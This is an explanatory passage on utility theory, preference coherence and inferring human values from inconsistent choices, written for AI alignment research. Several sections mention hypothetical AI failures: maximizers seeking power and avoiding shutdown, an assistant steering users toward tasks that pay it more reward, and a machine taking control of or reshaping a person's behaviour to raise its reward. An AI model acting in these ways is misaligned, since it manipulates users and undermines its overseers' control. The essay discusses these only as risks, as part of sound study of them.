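2. Transitivity: if the person likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, they like tea at least as much as water.
3. Independence: if the person prefers tea to coffee, they also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. The part that both lotteries share makes no difference.
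4. Continuity: if the person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, some gamble between tea and water is better than a certain coffee, and some other gamble between them is worse. Nothing is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

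Continuity also lets us measure utility. In the burning building example, we can set the utility of a safe rescue at 100 and death at 0. If the person thinks a rescue with bad burns is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a safe rescue and a 40% chance of death, then the rescue with burns has a utility of 60. An observer who has measured every outcome this way can predict the person's choice between any two lotteries over those outcomes.

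The theorem doesn't imply that people have numbers in their heads, or that they ought to value any particular thing. Yudkowsky makes the second point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, so logic alone can't determine whether pineapple is better than mushroom.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose someone prefers mushroom pizza to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the utility of mushroom would have to be higher than itself.

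These preferences can also cost the person money. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and will pay 10p to swap any pizza for one they prefer. They pay 10p to swap it for pineapple, 10p to swap that for onion, and 10p to swap that for mushroom. They now have a mushroom pizza again and are 30p poorer. Since their preferences haven't changed, a trader can keep offering the same three swaps, which is called a money pump, and after 100 rounds the person will have paid £30 for nothing.

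### Fewer questions, but one function to maximize

Coherence makes values much easier to learn. Suppose a machine needs to know which option a person would choose from every pair in a set of ten. There are 45 pairs, so if the answers were unrelated there would be $2^{45}$ possible patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion, and the machine would have to ask about every pair. If the person has a strict ranking, there are far fewer possibilities:

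$$10! = 3{,}628{,}800 \approx 2^{21.8}$$

The information to be learned falls from 45 bits to about 22, and a good sorting method can find the ranking with 22 questions. The machine needs fewer questions because it can infer some answers from others. Once the person has said they prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, the machine can infer that they prefer tea to water. The reduction grows with the number of options. A hundred options have 4,950 pairs, but a ranking of them contains only about 525 bits.

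Independence reduces what the machine has to learn even further. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, but after setting the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, the machine only has to learn eight numbers, one for each remaining outcome.

However, coherence may make values harder to satisfy. If one function represents everything a person wants, the obvious plan is to learn that function and give it to a powerful maximizer. Strong optimization then makes even small errors in the function harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also cites proofs that for a wide range of utility functions, maximizers seek power over their environment and avoid being shut down. If a person's preferences don't reduce to one function, designers have no single score to maximize and more reason to build systems with limited tasks.

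A learning method can also produce a single function for a person who doesn't have one. Suppose the pizza eater follows each of the three preferences 90% of the time, and a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to their choices. The best fit gives all three pizzas the same score, because each is usually chosen over one of the others and usually passed over for the other. The model then predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, when the actual split is 90-10. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the person doesn't care which pizza they get.

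### What people do when they choose

Preference reversals are one of the clearest findings from psychologists' research on incoherent preferences. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

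In one interview, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned a student about these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose Bet B all three times, but he always bid more for Bet A. When the interviewer asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If he were willing to buy and sell at his own prices, a trader could sell him Bet A for 550 points, swap it for Bet B, and buy Bet B back for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points.

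Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people pricing a bet start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. A large prize therefore affects the price they set more than it affects which bet they choose. Later, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

The evidence for cycles is much weaker. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested people with five gambles, which in 2007 dollars ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in probability, so someone might ignore the difference and choose the bigger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is much harder to ignore, so the same person might choose the smaller prize there, and their preferences would then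 form a cycle.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and picked eight who seemed likely to choose intransitively. Each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it at least half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), explain why this doesn't follow. They imagine a student whose adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences seem to form a cycle, but she teaches in a different building on each of the three days they meet, and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. She has a consistent ranking each day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her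 choices from all three days.

They therefore tested whether some mixture of rankings could explain a person's choices. For any three options, the probabilities have to satisfy:

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

Here $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another person might choose the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time. This person fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more sensible than the adviser's.

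Only one of Tversky's eight participants failed this test by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened and added two new sets of gambles. One student failed on two of the three sets, and nobody else failed on any. Two failures in 54 tests is no more than they would expect by chance. In simulations, the test detected 77% of a broad range of violations, so it probably would have detected frequent cycles.

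Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people violated his majority criterion. But the adviser violates it too, so these violations don't prove that people's preferences are cyclic.

These results support transitivity, but not the assumption that each person has one fixed utility function. The adviser has three rankings, and a machine can't determine which one applies without data on where she is teaching. The gamblers may also have switched between rankings, and if they did, nobody knows why.

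### Measuring how consistent people are

Economists can measure how far someone's choices are from maximizing a utility function. Suppose a shopper buys 4 kg of meat and 2 kg of vegetables when meat costs £2 a kilo and vegetables cost £1. The next month the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kg of meat and 4 kg of vegetables. She spends £10 each month, but each time she could have bought the other month's basket for £8. If more food is always better, each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought that month to the other one, so the two choices contradict each other.

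Her score on the critical cost efficiency index is 0.8. A utility function can explain her choices only if we allow her to overlook baskets that are up to 20% cheaper and just as good. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The trade-off between the accounts changed from one decision to the next. The average consistency score was 0.881. Younger, richer and more educated people tended to score higher. In the version published in 2014, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

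The index is a lenient test of coherence because it checks for a complete and transitive ordering but not for independence. A person who puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, even when the second account offers a better rate. When Choi and colleagues also counted mistakes of that kind, the average score fell to 0.733. These scores suggest that one utility function can roughly describe most people's choices in a simple task. But the function leaves a lot unexplained, which matters if the learner has to be very accurate.

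Consistency also varies from one setting to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave a similar task to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and compared the results with 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. They found no correlation between people's consistency in the experiment and their consistency in the supermarket. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on three different tasks were moderately correlated. Supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and their consistency depended on factors such as the season, the time of day and discounts.

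### Noise, context and preferences made up on the spot

Some inconsistency is just noise. A shopper picks up the wrong packet, or someone in an experiment misjudges an exchange rate. They have a preference, but their behaviour doesn't always match it. If the mistakes are random, a learner can average them out by collecting more data.

Averaging doesn't help when preferences depend on context. If a machine averaged the adviser's choices over the week, it would find a cycle in her preferences that doesn't appear on any single day. It needs to record where she teaches. Her values are then more complex, since the machine has to learn three rankings instead of one, but they can still be learned. Ranking ten options takes at most about 22 bits in one context and 88 bits in four, provided each choice is labeled with its context.

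The problem is harder when people work out what they prefer only when asked. The student with the two bets may not have had a price in mind for Bet A. When asked for one, he could have based it on the size of the prize, and when asked to choose between the bets, he could have focused more on his chances of winning. If so, neither answer is a mistaken report of a preference he already had. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people generally form preferences this way, and that interactions with AI systems help create the preferences the systems are supposed to learn.

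If that is right, more data of the same kind can make a machine confident in an answer that came from the way the question was asked. A machine that chooses how to ask can also influence the answers. For example, it can lead the student to value Bet A more highly by asking for prices instead of choices. *Constructive Alignment* points out that counting satisfied preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want.

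In practice, researchers can only partly separate these causes. Repeating a question reveals noise, as in the student's bids of 500, 650 and 550 for the same bet. Changing the form of the question reveals effects like his reversal, which went the same way every time and so is hard to explain as noise. Even when he made up a preference on the spot, he still wanted to win more points and lose fewer, whichever question he was answering. A learner might do better to look for goals like these than for a fixed value for every bet.

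### Whether rational agents have to be coherent

If incoherence is always a mistake, a machine would have some justification for correcting people's preferences before satisfying them. Yudkowsky and others have argued that incoherence is always a mistake, using what they call coherence theorems. These are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

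In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite shows that incoherent preferences leave an agent open to avoidable losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they are about an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does show that some policies are dominated, but only after assuming that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness rests on a doubtful assumption.

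Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, which differ from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preferential gap. A person with such a gap will still choose something if they have to, so being able to choose doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

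The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997. The person has the egg and swaps it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. Then they pay a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, since they don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, and end up where they started but a dollar poorer.

But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They have given up the egg, so they refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. He shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can plan ahead. The policy doesn't help the pizza eater, who strictly prefers each new pizza to the last and can only escape by refusing a swap they want.

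One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible ways of showing that incoherent agents lose out. Other defenders use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must have some coherent property, and such theorems do exist. But Thornley's argument still seems right about gaps in preferences, because an agent that follows his policy loses nothing by having them.

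Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a different criticism. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes it, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because a function could give the highest value to the exact history that took place. Coherence therefore doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

An observer can't call someone's choices incoherent without already assuming something about what the person cares about. The pizza eater is incoherent if they care only about pizza and money, but if they also enjoy swapping pizzas, the 30p was a fair price for entertainment.

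Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagreed with Shah. Such a force could arise because an agent that cares about money has a reason to change its preferences when it notices that it keeps paying for trades that return it to where it started. That gives some reason to expect advanced agents to get rid of cycles that cost them money, but much less reason to expect them to fill gaps in their preferences that cost them nothing.

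Shah's point implies that a person's coherence alone isn't enough for a value learner to learn what they value. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits these purchases values apples more than oranges. Another assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. The second function fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person will buy next. The learner therefore needs to limit which functions it considers, whether or not the person is coherent.

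### Options that nobody can rank

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly nicer kitchen abroad would make moving the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

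Some of these people might have a ranking without knowing it. This is hard to rule out in any one case, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that people really do have incomplete preferences.

Preferences are harder to learn when a person can't rank some pairs of options. With ten options, there are about 6.6 trillion possible patterns if strict preferences are still transitive. Identifying one takes about 43 bits, compared with 22 for a complete ranking without ties. The learner also has to let people say that they can't rank a pair. Datasets of forced choices don't record this, so a reward model trained on them will treat such a pair as a tie.

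This can cause trouble once a machine acts on the scores. If staying and emigrating have equal scores, the nicer kitchen makes emigrating score slightly higher. A maximizer will then always choose emigration, so a trivial detail decides one of the most important choices in the person's life. Even with accurate data about kitchens and countries, the machine would go wrong by assuming that it needed a complete ranking.

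### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think problems like this are a reason to stop treating preferences as the basic target of alignment. A preference is only a ranking of one option over another, without the reason for it. People's reasons usually involve richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health. A machine that doesn't know why someone preferred one option will have trouble predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

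One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. Someone comparing two jobs might first judge each one's research, comfort and culture. They would then try to weigh these against each other, which might produce a full ranking, a partial one or none at all, and finally decide. A machine that models these steps separately can learn that someone's judgement of the research stayed the same while the weight they gave it changed.

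A reward function, which gives each outcome a single score, can work well for a system with a narrow task, because people usually have no difficulty trading off quality against cost when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they plan a trip. The ratings that companies use to train language models are also mostly narrow judgements, such as how well an answer followed instructions. They don't measure what would be good for a person's life as a whole.

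An assistant that tries to maximize its total reward over time across many narrow tasks has an incentive to influence which tasks it gets. For example, if it gets a reward of 10 for summarizing an article and 2 for helping with a tax return, it has an incentive to persuade the user to ask for more summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should have complete preferences about how to do each task but no preference about which tasks it gets. They admit that nobody knows how to build such an assistant at scale, and that a fully coherent agent might also be made safe.

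One proposal for assistants that help people with many parts of their lives is to replace preferences with standards for what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate these standards. If someone were deciding whether to emigrate, an assistant that met the standards might lay out the case for each choice and leave the decision to them.

One objection is that this only moves the learning problem. A machine still has to learn what a good assistant does, and people's judgements about that could depend on how they are asked, just as the student's judgements about his bets did. But the standards for a role are probably easier to learn than everything a person values, because they cover less and people can discuss them openly. An assistant also can't always leave the decision to someone else. If it has to act quickly and can't reach the user, doing nothing is also a choice, so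 the standards need to cover cases that the user's own preferences don't settle.

Another objection is political. Despite its faults, satisfying people's preferences protects them from other people's ideas about what is good for them. If a majority decides what a good assistant does, someone with unusual values could get an assistant that refuses to help them live the way they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to avoid this by having different standards for different systems, but that only helps people who can find a system whose standards suit them.

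## Inferring values from inconsistent choices

People with consistent values can still make inconsistent choices. Someone on a diet may consistently want to lose weight and still eat cake every evening. A machine that inferred her values directly from her choices would conclude that she wants the cake and help her get more of it. To avoid this mistake, it has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it, but it can observe only her choices, which depend on both.

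Researchers who study this problem describe a person in two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person values. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and it includes the person's errors and biases as well as their competence. The result is a policy, $\pi$, which gives the person's action in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the dieter could have fruit each evening instead of cake. At least four explanations fit what she does:

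| Explanation | What she values | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and plans well | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Picks the higher reward | Buying more cake |
| She dislikes cake and plans perversely | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Picks the lower reward | Taking the cake away |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | Nothing |
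| She wants to lose weight and gives in to temptation | Fruit is better in the long run | Gives too much weight to the next few minutes | Keeping cake out of the house |

These explanations predict the same behavior tonight but imply different ways to help. Most people who knew about the diet would choose the last explanation, but a machine needs some reason to choose it too.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

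Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) assumes that a machine already knows exactly how the environment works and a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing. The machine only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

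They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. This planner is compatible with every reward function, so the policy alone can't rule any out. When a person plans well, an observer can often resolve ambiguity by watching them in a second environment, as in the café example. That doesn't help here because the policy already specifies what the person does in every environment.

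A machine that doesn't know the reward can act badly. Suppose it has to choose cake or fruit for the dieter, and the reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. The most it can lose by choosing wrongly is 2. It might lose that much whichever option it picks, and if it flips a coin, it might still lose 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, in general, however the machine acts, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

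The usual way around results like this is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both. They then use the policy itself to build three explanations:

1. The person values nothing, and the planner produces the policy anyway.
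2. The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for doing anything else. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs are called degenerate. If someone eats cake on Fridays and fruit on Mondays, one such pair implies that they want to do exactly that, and another implies that they hate doing it and always do what they hate most.

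All three pairs are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, because a program only has to run the planner on the reward. A few extra lines of code then turn the behaviour into a degenerate pair. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits:

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is the length of the extra code, which is small in any ordinary programming language. The inequality also holds for the simplest pair that fits, so no explanation is more than $c$ shorter than a degenerate pair.

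Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that versions of the problem remain when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, rules out the three pairs above but not mixtures of them. For example, a person might act from pure habit on weekdays and, at weekends, want to do exactly what they do.

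Preferring simple explanations also does little to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Any explanation can be changed by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. For the dieter who wants to lose weight, the reversed explanation is that she wants to gain it and her planner works against whatever she wants. If the two reversals take four extra bits to write, and a learner halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, it would still give the reversed values odds of 1 to 16 relative to the original ones, which is alarming if a powerful machine is going to act on the values it learns.

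### Whether the sensible explanation could be the simplest

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, but they only conjectured that the sensible explanation is longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain a lot of information about that person's biases. In a 2004 paper, Dan Ariely and colleagues reported that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify the size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. If so, a sensible explanation depends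 on information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values without finding one.

A critic replied online in 2019 that these arguments show only that the sensible explanation is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might store a person's values and planner and run the planner on the values. If so, each degenerate pair would have to contain the sensible pair, because it contains a complete description of the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would correctly favour the sensible one.

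The critic also thought the argument proved too much, because the same reasoning seems to apply to physics. Someone could describe the universe with empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists every event in history, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

Armstrong answered that simplicity helps physicists predict events, just as it helps predict what a person will do, but separating a person's values from their errors is an additional step that doesn't improve any prediction. He also argued that a sensible pair contains information that a degenerate one lacks. We can use a sensible pair to calculate how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, whereas in a degenerate pair the shortfall is the same for every choice, and usually zero. The sensible pair must therefore have a longer description, unless some simple rule derives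 the pattern of errors from the behaviour, and nobody has found such a rule.

The critic is right that this leaves a gap. Nobody knows the shortest description of human behaviour, so nobody knows whether it contains a planner and a reward. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because adding two minus signs that cancel out doesn't change a theory's predictions, even about experiments that nobody runs, whereas a machine that acts on reversed values will do the opposite of what people want.

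In the end the critic also suspected that simplicity wouldn't be enough. The simplest account of a human mind probably has many components, and people would have to debate which ones represent values and which represent errors. Another participant in the discussion thought it very unlikely that people have an internal reward that they try to maximize. So both sides expected that someone would have to specify what counts as a mistake.

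### How much a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call these views normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. People must already have them, because they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat things as rational agents to predict what they will do. According to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, however, we attribute preferences to people to work out what would satisfy them. An attribution that predicts someone's behavior very well can therefore be useless for helping them.

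Even the very weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed values. Armstrong estimated that two bits of information would rule out all three degenerate pairs. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place, and a designer who kept adding information to exclude them would eventually have written the sensible answer by hand. Still, he guessed that a few assumptions would be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

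Looking inside a person's mind could also help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may be calling because she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be trying to charm Bob, so she wants him to win and has decided from his confidence that his hand is better. She would call in both cases. If we could see that her brain used the cards to make the decision, we would conclude that she wanted the money. However, we would first need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, which also requires assumptions.

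In practice, most researchers make an assumption about the planner and test whether a machine can then recover the reward.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built two kinds of error into their model of how people plan. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. They can also be inconsistent over time. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their minds and take the $100.

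Hyperbolic discounting explains this pattern. It divides the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures the person's impatience, so the value rises steeply just before the reward arrives.

Suppose Alice is walking to a vegetarian café five steps away, and her route passes a doughnut shop after three steps. A meal at the café is worth 18 to her, a doughnut is worth 10, and $k$ is 1:

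| | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 | 18 ÷ 6 = 3 |
| At the shop door | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 18 ÷ 3 = 6 |

In an example from Evans and colleagues, a woman sets out for a café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats a doughnut instead. They call her a naive agent because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. Another woman, Beth, has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

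Their program considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how impatient they are, how randomly they act, and whether they foresee temptation. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of these people would probably have taken the observed route:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the full description of a person. From Alice's walk alone, the program infers that she either is acting very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, since she headed towards the café, but not far more, since she stopped for the doughnut.

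In another test, someone went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. A standard model would infer that this person prefers doughnuts and treat the third trip as random error. The new model gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They showed 120 people evidence that the walker liked the café, then had them rate explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's. Giving in to temptation and avoiding it got the highest ratings. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without that evidence, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program's three most plausible explanations matched theirs. For the three trips, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, close to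 the program's 59%. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

These experiments suggest that the program makes some of the same assumptions that people do. They can't establish that its inferences are correct, because the walkers were imaginary and the inferences were judged against human opinion. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, human judgement is a reasonable source of normative assumptions, but a machine that copies it will also copy people's blind spots.

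### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists have described hundreds of biases and probably haven't found them all. A machine designed around the wrong one can badly misjudge what people value. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a machine designed to account only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

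They therefore tried to learn the planner from data by training a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions. They then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still doesn't exclude the reversed values, so they tested two additional assumptions. In one version, they gave the machine the person's rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to rational, so they started training from a network that imitated a perfect planner.

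They tested both versions on simulated people walking through small grids with seven rewarded squares. Six of these people made no random errors, although five of the six had a bias, such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or impatience. The other six had the same planners with random errors added. The table gives the reward that a machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of six:

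| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes random errors only | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner worked best overall. But for people who made no random errors, it did no better than assuming they were perfect, and an exact calculation based on that assumption beat both. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because even a biased person often ends up at the best square, which reveals where it is. The neural network was also a rather inaccurate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of adapting to biases, though better networks might change that.

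The results also include an example of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A network whose training did not start from a near-rational planner predicted a perfect planner's moves in rearranged grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a network whose training did. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the maximum on average across the 12 simulated people, compared with 86% for the other network. A developer who chose the network that predicted behaviour better would therefore have chosen the one that inferred much worse rewards.

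### When mistakes reveal values

Biases can make a person's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrational planner, including ones that were too optimistic, too short-sighted, or too confident that they could control random events. They measured how much a machine could learn about each planner's reward when it knew exactly how that planner erred. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational planner. The exception was a planner with a distorted sense of gains and losses.

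Behaviour carries information about a reward only if different rewards lead to different behaviour. A perfectly disciplined dieter refuses cake whether she likes it a little or a lot. If another dieter resists sponge cake but always gives in to chocolate, we learn which one she likes more. In the same way, the rate of random errors reveals how strongly people prefer one option to another, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisy behaviour identifies it exactly.

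The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where a machine needed two bits of information to identify the right one. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so their behaviour supplied less than 0.01 bits. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, and that behaviour supplied about one bit.

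This is encouraging, since real people make systematic mistakes. But the machine gets the full benefit only if its model of those mistakes is precise, and these experiments used only simulated people.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when a machine wrongly assumes that a person's systematic errors are random. The damage from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. In some cases the machine would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess.

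Alice's walks show how this can happen. Suppose a machine initially thinks that she is equally likely to prefer the café or the doughnut shop, and assumes that people go to the place they prefer 90% of the time. It watches her end up at the doughnut shop three times. Under its model, the odds that she prefers doughnuts are:

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.1^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.001} = 729$$

The machine now assigns a probability of more than 99.8% to something false. If its model had included the fact that she gives in to temptation whenever she passes the shop, it would have predicted that she would end up there whichever place she preferred. Her walks would then have been no evidence of her preference, and the probability would have stayed at 50%. With the wrong model, each additional walk raises the probability it assigns to the false conclusion.

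Short-sighted people cause a similar error. In one of the simulations, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A short-sighted person takes the small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice the other. A machine that assumes people make only random errors infers that the two rewards are almost equally good.

The model doesn't have to be perfect, however. Chan and colleagues found that a machine that assumed the right kind of bias often did much better than one that assumed random errors, even if it misjudged the strength of the bias. It also did better when it modeled someone as short-sighted but used the wrong mathematical description of short-sightedness. A rough model of people's biases may therefore prevent the worst errors, although these tests only covered simple environments.

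The type of mistake also matters. In Shah and colleagues' grids, treating a biased person as rational reduced the machine's reward only slightly when the person made no random errors. But treating an unbiased person who made random errors as a perfect planner reduced the reward to 8.5% of the maximum. A perfect planner never takes a wrong step, so the machine has to treat every random step as deliberate.

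Even an accurate model can be dangerous, depending on what a machine does with it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that maximizes someone's reward, and correctly models the person as pursuing it badly, can increase the reward by taking control of their behaviour. If the machine assigns a small probability to the person having wanted something easy to satisfy all along, it might gain even more by changing their behaviour to suit that reward. They compare this with a system that shows people manipulative adverts and infers from the sales that people really like the products. They acknowledge that their model cannot represent a person's interest in making their own decisions.

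### People who are still learning

People also make poor choices because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone who has just joined a film service might watch ten genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a machine can infer about a person's preferences while the person is still learning them. The machine sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

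One of their models assumes only that the person eventually learns to choose well, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices. Regret is the total reward the person would have got by always choosing the best option, minus what they actually got. If total regret after 10,000 films is 100, for example, the average loss is 0.01 per film.

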